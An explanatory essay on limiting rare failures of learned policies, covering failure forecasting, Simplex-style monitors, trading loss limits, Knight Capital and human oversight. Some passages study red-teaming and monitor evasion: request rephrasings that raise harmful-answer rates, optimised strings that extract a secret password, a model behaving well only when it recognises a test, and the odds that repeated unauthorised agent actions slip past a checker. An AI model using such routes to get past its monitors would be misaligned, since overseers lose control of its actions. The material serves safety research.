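Testers can save time by concentrating on situations that are likely to cause failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from the humanoid's starting position, whether the policy would fail. The finished policy failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the second network learned from the failures of earlier, less capable versions. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions at random, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the humanoid fell.

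The median search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. That is about six minutes instead of 77 hours, though training the second network took another 70 minutes. In a driving simulator, the median search took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. A simpler search, which reran the starting positions that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one of the humanoid policies. That policy had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others.

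A search like this finds failures but does not measure how common they are. To estimate that, testers use *importance sampling*, in which they test some situations more often than they occur in use and give each failure there less weight. Suppose 1 per cent of starting positions are hard, and the policy falls in one of every 100 runs from a hard position and never from an easy one. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random runs will probably contain no fall at all. If the tester starts half of the 1,000 runs from hard positions, about five will end in a fall. Hard positions are 50 times as common in this test as in use, so each fall counts as one-fiftieth of a fall. The estimate is 5/50 falls in 1,000 runs, or 1 in 10,000.

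This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals the true rate, as long as every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. The estimate from a single test can still be far from the true rate. Suppose the policy also falls once in 10,000 runs from easy positions, which doubles the true rate. In 95 tests out of 100, the 500 easy runs will contain no fall, and the estimate will be about half the true rate, making the policy look safer than it is. In most of the others, one fall from an easy position, which counts almost double, will push the estimate to about ten times the true rate.

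Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for random sampling. For the driving simulator, it needed 750 runs, compared with 11,000. They acknowledged that the method is not enough if the finished policy fails in ways that look nothing like the failures of its earlier versions.

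Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on a language model's answers. They make an unsafe copy of the model by taking the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then adding a multiple of that difference to the copy's activity as it writes. The copy gives harmful answers often, and they weight each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. If the original would write a particular answer once in 100,000 tries and the copy once in 100, that answer counts as one-thousandth. The weights vary widely when the copy differs too much from the original, so the team blends the two models' probabilities and can switch back to the original model after the first few words.

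The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The check used 10,000 ordinary answers per request, so it cannot confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion and depend entirely on the copy producing the right kinds of harmful answer.

More troublingly, rewording a request can greatly change the estimated risk. The team had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 per cent. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that another is safe, and a tester has to cover many wordings. The method also requires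 access to the model's internals and an automatic judge of harm, which can make mistakes. The experiments covered only single answers from small models that do not reason at length before answering, not the long tasks that AI agents carry out.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling still has to produce failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast failures from tests that may not have produced any. The method uses the probability p that a request produces the harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the tester never sees such an answer.

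The method has four steps:

1. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, work out S, the share of requests that score at least as high. (Statisticians call S the survival probability.)
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = a × score + b, to those ten points. The slope a is negative, because fewer requests reach higher scores.
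4. To forecast for n requests, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 requests. The highest score is −1.5, where S is 1/1,000 and ln S is −6.91. The tenth highest is −2.5, where S is 1/100 and ln S is −4.61. If the eight scores between them lie on the same line, a is −2.30 and b is −10.36. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then raises the highest score by 1.

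| Number of requests (n) | Score that one request in n reaches | Probability of a harmful answer | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% | Tenth highest in the test |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Highest in the test |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | +0.5 | 55% | Forecast |

No request in this test had much more than a 1 per cent chance of success, but the forecast is that a set of 100,000 requests will include one that succeeds more than half the time when tried repeatedly.

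Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have been far off.

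Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because a computer can calculate that without sampling any answers. A model can phrase the same recipe in many ways, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Importance sampling can reduce the computation needed for this kind of measurement. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate the risk of 7,725 rephrased requests, and the estimates for 30 per cent of them closely predicted the worst risks among the rest.

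Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while the busiest chatbots handle billions of requests a day. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, but real attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. For example, attackers found new ways to beat KataGo after each new defence.

### When the forecast goes wrong

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026) splits the difference between the forecast and the actual worst score into a rank effect, a curvature effect, a gap due to missing failure modes, and a remainder.

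The rank effect arises because the ten highest scores in a test are partly a matter of luck, but the method treats each as if it stood exactly where its rank implies. Extending a line through these points therefore gives a forecast that is too high on average, even if the true relationship is straight. With ten points and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average excess is 1.53 times the rise in score when the number of requests grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). In the example, that rise is 0.43, so the excess is 0.66. Subtracting it would lower the forecast for 100,000 requests from 55 per cent to 31 per cent. A forecast that is too high is safer than one that is too low, and this upward bias fits the finding that only a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

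Curvature makes the forecast too high again if the number of high-scoring requests falls off faster than the line implies, and lowers it if the number falls off more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum measured several scores on a large collection of real chatbot conversations and found that the tails varied greatly in shape, so no single correction would suit them all.

The dangerous error occurs when the test misses a whole type of failure. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a trick unlike anything in the others. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the trick, while a deployment of 100,000 requests is almost certain to include it. The forecaster then extrapolates from ordinary requests, although the worst request in deployment will be of another type. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's examples, the forecast put the worst request's chance of success at 35 per cent,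 when it was actually 93 per cent.

A better curve would not help, because the ordinary scores contain no information about the trick. A correction learned from past forecasts would help only if the size of the gap happened to be predictable from the ordinary scores, and a larger test would help only if it were large enough to include the trick.

### Training a model to fail predictably

To improve forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. Their program repeatedly splits a pool of tasks into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, uses the test to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared error of the forecasts. The simplest version often made a model predictable by making it worse. In one illustrative run, the forecast became much more accurate, but the worst request's chance of success rose from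 93 to 98 per cent. The final version therefore blocks adjustments that would raise the risk on any task.

They tested it in two experiments, both designed so that the mock test would usually miss the worst type of task. In the first, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, received a one-word password and an instruction never to reveal it. Each password had a pool of 935 attempts to extract it, about three of which were strings that a computer had optimised to defeat the model. The mock test contained only 44 attempts. In the second experiment, a policy had to cross an eight-by-eight grid, and about one layout in 650 was full of traps. The mock test had 96 layouts and the mock deployment had 1,920, so there was about an 82 per cent chance that trap-filled layouts would appear in the deployment but not in the test.

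The table shows the factor by which the squared error of the worst-case forecast fell on passwords and layouts that the program had not trained on. "Correction" means a simple adjustment to the forecast, learned from the training examples.

| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | Under 20 | 6 |
| Ordinary training to reduce the risk | Under 20 | 15 |
| Ordinary training plus correction | Under 20 | 26 |
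| Training for predictability | About 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictability plus correction | About 75 | 52 |

The models also became safer. In the password game, training for predictability and ordinary training both reduced the worst-case chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, but training for predictability changed the model's behaviour on everyday chat requests less than a hundredth as much as ordinary training did. On the grid, the policy's worst shortfall from the best possible result fell to about 29% of its original size after training for predictability and about 38% after ordinary training.

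Training for predictability helped much less with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Over three runs, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 1.4, or 1.65 with the correction. One reason is that forecasts for this model were already better, which left less to gain. It is unclear how much the training would help the far larger models that companies now release.

A more basic limit is that the training pools contained the rare failures. The passwords in the final evaluation were new, but the optimised strings and the traps were of the same types as those in training. The experiments therefore show only that a developer who knows about a type of failure can make it easier to forecast from a test that happens to miss it. They did not test types of failure that were absent from the training pools.

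### Failures that no test has sampled

One line of research tries to estimate the chance of a failure without finding any situation that causes it. In September 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed doing this by analysing the network's internal workings. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once, and each is too large 1 per cent of the time. If the 20 are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to establish by sampling. If one common cause drives all 20, however, the chance could be as high as 1 per cent. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how well it models the relationships between the quantities. One simple version approximates the activity in each layer of the network by a bell curve in many dimensions and calculates how the next layer transforms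 it.

The approach could also help with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A search might never catch such a model. But the model would have some small chance of mistaking a test for real use, or the reverse, and an estimate based on its internals might detect that chance. The Center's methods did no better than importance sampling in the experiments it had run by then.

Until something like this works, testing can put an upper bound on how often an unknown failure occurs, but the bound may be too weak to rely on. After 30 million trips without a failure, an unseen type of failure could still occur once in 10 million trips. A fleet that makes a million trips a day would then have such a failure every ten days on average. Even that bound assumes that future trips resemble the test trips. The trading firm has a harder problem because it cannot test on next year's market.

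## The second view: stop the policy by fixed rules, without waiting for a person

Even after all its testing, the trading firm's policy may fail in ways nobody has seen. People who hold the second view accept this and limit the policy with a fixed rule. A rule such as "if the account has lost $10 million, sell everything" works without anyone knowing why the account is losing money, whether the cause is forced selling, a software bug or something nobody has thought of.

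One argument for such rules is that engineers can check them much more easily than a large neural network. A loss limit has one input and two outcomes, so a programmer can test it thoroughly in an afternoon. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, note that mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour are not yet practical for networks as large as those that drive cars. The safeguard they describe for such a car is a geometric calculation on laser measurements. It is proven to detect every obstacle at least kx + b high, where x is the distance to the obstacle and k and b are constants that depend on the sensor and the detection program.

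The other argument is speed. A program can compare a loss with a limit many times a second, whereas a person has to notice the problem, work out what it means and find the right button.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) build on the first argument in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda without experiments. They want developers to seek guarantees for the whole system instead of for the network inside it, with a verified controller that takes over when a monitor detects a violation.

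### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for such a safeguard is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its parts: a learned controller that performs well but comes with no guarantee, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. In a typical version, the following happens many times a second:

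1. Sensors measure the system's state, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle.
2. The learned controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor predicts the state that this action would produce.
4. If the fallback controller could still bring the system to safety from that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor discards it and the fallback controller takes over.
5. Once the system is well away from danger, the monitor gives control back to the learned controller.

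The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and its fallback controller can slow it by 5 metres a second every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. If the monitor runs every half-second, the car covers 10 metres between checks. At 48 metres from an obstacle, the car can still stop in time, but by the next check it will be 38 metres away and too close to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at 48 metres, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

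A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it is certain to stabilise the system. The trading firm's equivalent is the set of positions that its fallback program can sell in time. If the market can absorb $10 million of sales a minute, a $200 million position takes 20 minutes to sell, so the firm has to start selling while it can still afford 20 minutes of losses.

One way to find the region is to look for a quantity, similar to energy, that always falls while the fallback controller is in control. Any state where this quantity is low enough is recoverable. Nesti and colleagues used this method for a machine that balances a pole. Equations that cover every dangerous situation are hard to write for a rover, so there they used a simpler safety envelope, which can limit things like speed and distance from obstacles.

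They also separated the monitor from the network. Both run on one chip, which a small supervising program divides into two isolated halves. The network runs on Linux in one half. The other half runs the monitor and the fallback controller and controls the sensors and motors, so the network can only propose actions. If the Linux half crashes, is hacked or responds too late, the monitor can still switch to the fallback controller.

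Isolation is less useful if the monitor relies on information from the network. Bansal and colleagues worked out when a monitor can do so safely. Their monitor checks for obstacles that the network has missed. It must not use anything that the network's obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then cause both to miss the same obstacle. It can use the network's lane estimates, since errors in those do not cause the network to miss obstacles.

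With lane information, the monitor brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away. An earlier version braked to a full stop for all of them. But if the network gets both the lanes and the obstacles wrong, the new version is more likely to crash than the old one.

The proof also assumes that the obstacles are stationary and the sensors work. Heavy smoke like that at the Las Vegas fire could keep the sensors from working.

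### A Simplex system on a real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) put a Simplex system on a wheeled robot for city streets. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path, as it might when delivering parcels along a pavement. Its two fallback controllers were versions of a simple program that steers towards a point farther along the path. One was slower but could recover from more positions.

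The team calculated in advance the distances and headings from which each fallback could return the robot to the path without breaking the 1-metre limit. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version. They repeated the calculation for different ranges of curvature, because a robot that can recover on one bend may not be able to on another. While the robot is driving, the monitor only looks up whether the predicted state is in the stored region for the path ahead. The lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a 50-millisecond control cycle.

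In the first tests, the main controller was an ordinary steering program, which the team made fail by reversing its steering for three seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs, the robot never strayed more than 98 centimetres from the path, even though the monitor predicted only one cycle ahead. The simulation used the same equations as the advance calculation. On the real robot, with 5 to 10 faults in each test, predicting one cycle ahead was far from enough. The results in the table are totals across three curvatures and across tests with each fallback alone and both together.

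| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Times a fallback took over | Breaches of the 1-metre limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds (one cycle) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Predicting farther ahead compensates for these omissions by making the monitor switch earlier. All three breaches at 0.5 seconds happened when the robot had both fallbacks. With either one alone it stayed within the limit, so having both made the safeguard less reliable.

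The team then used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, with the monitor predicting 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 42 centimetres of the path. A fallback took over about once per run, for at most about a second, not counting some activations at the start and end of the track. Three runs is a small sample, and the tests with deliberate faults are better evidence that the safeguard works.

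The team found the figure of 0.75 seconds by experiment, without a proof. On the real robot, the 1-metre limit is therefore a test result, and it may not hold in untested conditions such as an icy pavement. Even so, a short steering program whose state consists of a distance and an angle is easier to test than a network that might take any action.

### Designing a trigger-to-action map

A trading firm's equations for the market are less reliable than those for a robot's wheels, so the firm has to choose its triggers and actions by hand. *Tail-Safe Hedging* gives an unusually specific set of triggers and actions. Most of the triggers measure how hard the safety layer is working, which may reveal a problem before the account loses money.

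| Measurement | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed limits | The safety layer relaxes a limit for a set number of steps in a row, between one and three | Shrink trades and alert the model-risk team; freeze trade sizes if it happens again |
| Speed of trading | Over ten minutes, the 95th percentile of trading speed is above 95% of the maximum | Lower the maximum and stagger orders |
| Direction of trades | During the day, fewer than 85% of trades pass a check that their direction fits the policy's signals | Require stronger signals and review them; if that fails, switch to the plain optimiser |
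| Changes to the policy | The policy changes by more than a set amount in five updates | Penalise large changes more and slow the training schedule |
| Solver | The solver fails or runs out of time | Switch to the plain optimiser |

A computer can measure all of these without judgement, and the responses escalate from making smaller trades to replacing the policy. Responsibility also moves up with severity. Traders and market-risk staff handle ordinary corrections, model-risk and compliance staff handle relaxed limits, and operations staff handle solver failures.

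But the paper's instructions conflict. Its severity table calls for a partial freeze whenever the safety layer relaxes a limit, while its runtime triggers shrink trades first and freeze only if it happens again. A firm needs a single list that assigns a response to each event, so that a program and a risk officer respond to the same event in the same way.

It also needs an order of precedence for when several triggers fire at once, which the paper does not give. In a crash, for example, one trigger might slow trading because orders are coming too fast, while another calls for a quick sale because losses are too high. A sensible rule is to take the action that leaves the least at risk, which here is the sale. Taking the most restrictive action would be worse, because a freeze on all orders restricts the policy more than a sale does but leaves the firm with its losing position. If the invented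 account's loss jumps from $4 million to $11 million between two readings, the program should close out the position immediately, without first selling half.

The threshold for leaving a state should differ from the one for entering it. Under its map, the firm cuts positions at a loss of $5 million and lifts the restriction only when the loss is back under $3 million. If both thresholds were $5 million, a loss that hovered around that figure would make the firm repeatedly sell and buy back the same contracts, paying trading costs each time. Jäger and colleagues' robot has a similar gap. A fallback takes over at the edge of a large region and gives control back only in a much smaller one near the path. Shrinking the smaller region by up to 20 per cent in simulation made no consistent difference, probably because the gap was already wide.

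Finally, the map needs a default for when the monitor itself fails. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so it can look the same as a working monitor with nothing to report. The usual solution is a regular signal from the monitor. For example, it could send a message every second to the program that connects the firm to the exchange. If that program receives nothing for three seconds, it cancels open orders and accepts only new orders that shrink a position.

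The default should not depend on whatever has just failed. When the solver in *Tail-Safe Hedging* fails, the system switches to a plain optimiser, which also has to solve an optimisation problem, so the same fault might stop both.

*Tail-Safe Hedging* reports no breaches of its hard limits when the solver found a solution without relaxing any of them. This is true by construction, and the paper doesn't guarantee the limits in other cases. All its experiments used synthetic markets. Its thresholds are examples, so a firm would have to determine its own.

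### Counting blocked actions

For a software agent, a map can be as simple as a counter. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an auto mode in which a second language model checks potentially harmful actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and returns control to the user, or ends the run if the agent is unattended.

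A single block only makes the agent try again, so the checker can make mistakes without ruining a long task. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. At that rate, three false blocks in a row are extremely unlikely if the mistakes are independent. But the count toward the limit of twenty grows over the whole session. An agent that takes 5,000 harmless actions would get twenty false blocks on average, so this limit could end a very long unattended run that was going well.

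The counters also allow a misbehaving agent several attempts. The checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If it judged each attempt independently, at least one of three such attempts would get past it 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.83³). The attempts would often resemble one another, so the figure could be higher or lower. Three attempts may be too many when the action can't be undone, such as deleting a company's only copy of its data.

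The counter is a fixed rule that a programmer can verify in a minute, but its input comes from the checker, which is a learned policy. If the checker allows a dangerous action, the counter cannot react to it.

### How much can the firm lose after the limit?

As the trading firm found, a stop-out rule does not keep the loss to its limit. Some time goes by before the monitor notices that the loss has passed the limit (the detection delay), and more before the stop takes effect (the action delay). During both delays, the loss can grow as fast as the policy's maximum loss rate allows. Closing the remaining positions then costs money too. Adding these up gives a bound:

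loss ≤ limit + maximum loss rate × (detection delay + action delay) + cost of closing out

Suppose the loss limit is $1 million and the policy can lose $10 million a minute. If a program detects the loss and acts within one second, the account can lose another $167,000, for a total of about $1.2 million before closing costs. If a person takes ten minutes, the account can lose another $100 million, for a total of $101 million.

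Lowering the limit hardly helps when a person has to stop the policy, because even a limit of zero would allow a loss of $100 million during the ten-minute reaction. A low limit also stops policies that are merely unlucky. To keep the total loss under $2 million with the same $1 million limit, the reaction has to take less than six seconds. The firm could instead keep the ten-minute reaction and reduce the policy's positions until it cannot lose more than $100,000 a minute.

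### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost about $10 million a minute on the morning of 1 August 2012. Its software was not a learned policy, but the bound applies to any automated system.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, describes how Knight installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. On the eighth server, a setting intended for the new code switched on an old function that no longer tracked how many shares it had traded. While processing 212 customer orders, the server kept sending orders to the market long after it had bought or sold enough shares to fill them. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake, and lost more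 than $460 million.

Knight already had a limit that could have prevented most of the loss. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a position limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so the account would have reached the limit almost at once. The eventual loss was about 7 per cent of the value of the positions. If an automatic block had taken effect ten seconds after the account reached the limit, the positions would have grown to about $27 million, and a 7 per cent loss would have been just under $2 million. This estimate is rough because the speed of trading varied. The account also held ordinary positions, so a strict limit might sometimes have caused false stops.

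Knight relied on people to watch its positions. Their main screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

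The engineers then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which switched on the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. They had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic position limit would have stopped the orders even if no one understood the fault.

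Knight could have built such a stop, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically at a loss limit. It also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data to quote live prices. Knight made changes to address that error but did not review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

In its order, the SEC also criticises Knight for lacking a simple check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check could have been triggered before any loss, because 212 orders entered the router and millions left it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders beyond preset capital limits.

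### Sudden jumps and exposure caps

The bound assumes that losses build up at a limited rate. But if an index closes on Friday and opens 10 per cent lower on Monday, a firm with a $200 million position in it loses $20 million, and even a fast monitor can't prevent the loss because nothing can be sold in between. The firm has to add to the bound the size of its position multiplied by the largest jump it expects.

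The firm controls only one part of that term, its position, and has to limit it beforehand. To lose no more than $10 million in a jump of 20 per cent, it must never hold more than $50 million. The 20 per cent figure is a judgement about a rare event and could be too low.

For a car, speed is the equivalent of position size. Bansal and colleagues set a maximum safe speed based on the distance at which their laser calculation is certain to detect an obstacle. If that distance is 40 metres, the maximum is about 64 km/h for a car that reacts in half a second and brakes as in the earlier example.

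A cap on the size of an order does not always cap the loss. An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares, usually 100, at a fixed price called the strike. The buyer can lose only what they paid for the option. Someone who sells the right to buy shares without owning any may have to buy them at the market price, however high it is, so the possible loss has no upper limit.

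Traders can limit this risk by buying a second option as protection. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) illustrates this with put options, which give the holder the right to sell shares at a set price (the strike). A trader sells a put with a strike of $100, buys another with a strike of $95, and receives $1 a share for the pair. If the share price falls to zero, the trader loses $4 a share, or $400 on a contract of 100 shares. If the trader had sold only the first put for the same $1, the loss would be $99 a share, or $9,900. A limit of one contract per order would allow the trade with or without the second put. An attacker could exploit this by publishing true statements about how seldom the protective put pays off, which might persuade an AI agent to leave it out.

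Wang and Saxena surveyed 26 systems built for AI agents that trade options. They included all eight broker interfaces they found for agents, as well as open-source and academic projects.

| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can reach an unbounded loss | 13 of 26 |
| Can act without a mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Enforce a limit on orders outside the language model | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
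| Calculate the maximum possible loss and enforce a limit on it before each trade | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |

Four of the 13 systems that can reach an unbounded loss enforce a limit on order size. Code from the broker Webull contains limits on order value and quantity, but the part that handles options never uses them. Knight's $2 million limit had the same flaw. At another broker, tastytrade, an agent must complete a trial run of each order before placing it, but the same agent can then approve the order.

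Wang and Saxena scored the systems from public code and documents, so a system in use may be safer or less safe than its score. They chose nine of the 26 systems to illustrate different designs. The other 17 were all the systems they found in those 17 systems' categories, and 11 of them can reach an unbounded loss. A broker will usually try to close a customer's position before the loss becomes extreme, but a sudden price jump can defeat this safeguard too. In 2018 the price of natural gas rose 18 per cent after a fund run by people had sold unprotected options on it. The fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

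Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the worst possible loss before accepting an agent's order, and reject the order if that loss is unbounded or above a cap. Brokers should calculate this for each option separately as well as for the whole order, because the sale might go through without the protective purchase. One small project, alpaca-options-agent, avoids this risk by sending the sale and purchase as a single order. Its fixed rules also screen every trade first, and the language model can only veto trades that pass. The project has no stars on GitHub and trades only with pretend money.

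### What EU and UK rules require

Trading firms in the EU and the UK must by law be able to stop their algorithms. *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), part of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, carries over the text of an EU regulation. Article 12 requires a firm to have "kill functionality," the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to.

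The article requires firms to be able to cancel orders but does not specify when they must do so or whether a program should trigger the cancellation. It also covers only unfilled orders. By the time Knight stopped, cancelling its open orders would still have left it with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Article 14 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding positions and to make sure they can shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

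Other articles limit exposure and speed. Before using an algorithm, a firm must set limits on its positions and on the price, value and number of its orders. Automatic controls must block orders that are unusually large or that threaten the firm's risk limits. The firm must also count how often a strategy repeats. After a preset number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member switches it back on.

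In addition to automatic controls, the regulation requires the trader in charge and a risk team that does not report to that trader to monitor an algorithm in real time while it is trading. In exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, a firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked if the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

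## The third view: let a person decide

When staff release an order that the automatic controls have blocked, they overrule a rule because they think it is wrong in that case. People who hold the third view want more of this judgement. They argue that a rule covers only the cases its writers foresaw, and that they seldom foresee rare conditions.

The firm's loss limit depends on a single number. At 10:30 the risk officer could have called other firms and learned that several large funds were selling because they needed cash, a reason the price data do not record. If a wrong price in a data feed had caused the loss, the officer could also have discovered the error and kept the firm from selling everything for no reason.

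*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes a similar division between code and people. Code should check whether an order exceeds a risk cap, since that is arithmetic, but a person should decide whether a stop-loss is too tight, since that takes judgement.

A person can also answer for the result. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), researchers at the bank Santander's AI lab, warn in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* that several AI agents can together produce an outcome that no component accounts for and no owner can explain or answer for. If the head of risk approves a trade, a client or a court can ask that person for reasons. If a loss limit stops the trade, they can only question whoever set the limit.

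### The legal duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This oversight is meant especially for risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, and people who hold the third view want a person to decide for the same reason.

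For most systems, a supervisor who is able to step in can satisfy the article. It requires approval in advance only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though this rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The duty does not apply yet. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply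 by 2 August 2030.

The duty will not cover all the systems discussed so far. Annex III does not list securities trading, so the duty probably would not apply to the firm's policy. For robots that count as machinery, Article 3 of the same regulation directs the Commission to add requirements for AI safety components to the machinery rules instead.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

A person cannot review every action of a policy that acts many times a second, so the policy needs a way to choose which decisions to refer to a person.

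The simplest way is *selective prediction*, in which the policy acts when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. If 60 of the mistakes are among the 200 decisions with the lowest confidence, referring those 200 to a person leaves the policy with 40 mistakes in 800 decisions, so its error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent.

Selective prediction does not account for how well the person would decide. *Learning to defer* takes this into account by training on records of the person's decisions as well as the policy's. The policy learns to hand over a decision when the expected loss from its own mistakes exceeds the expected loss from the person's mistakes plus a penalty for asking.

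Suppose a wrong order costs $10,000 and asking a trader costs $500 in time and delay. If the policy has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the trader has a 2 per cent chance, acting costs $1,000 on average and asking costs $700, so the policy should ask. If the trader has an 8 per cent chance of being wrong, asking costs $1,300 and the policy should act.

Neither method is reliable in a rare condition. The policy described earlier was 99.97 per cent confident in buying after a fall far larger than any in its training data, so a confidence threshold would not have referred the decision to the trader. Learning to defer requires estimates of how often the policy and the trader are each wrong in a given kind of situation, and ten years of data with one day of forced selling provide almost no information about how often either is wrong on such days.

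*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a paper on steering language-model agents, reports that thresholds on uncertainty also interrupt runs that would have succeeded, and that the best signal for detecting a failing run is not the best for finding the step at which to intervene. The paper therefore uses one program to estimate how much an intervention would help at each step, and another to decide whether to intervene at all, with a limit on how often it may interrupt successful runs.

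### Asking for help by conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* calculates the threshold from past cases and comes with a guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots whose plans come from a language model. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, the robot should ask which one. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

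1. Collect N past situations in which the right action is known. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
3. In a new situation, form a set of all the actions to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.
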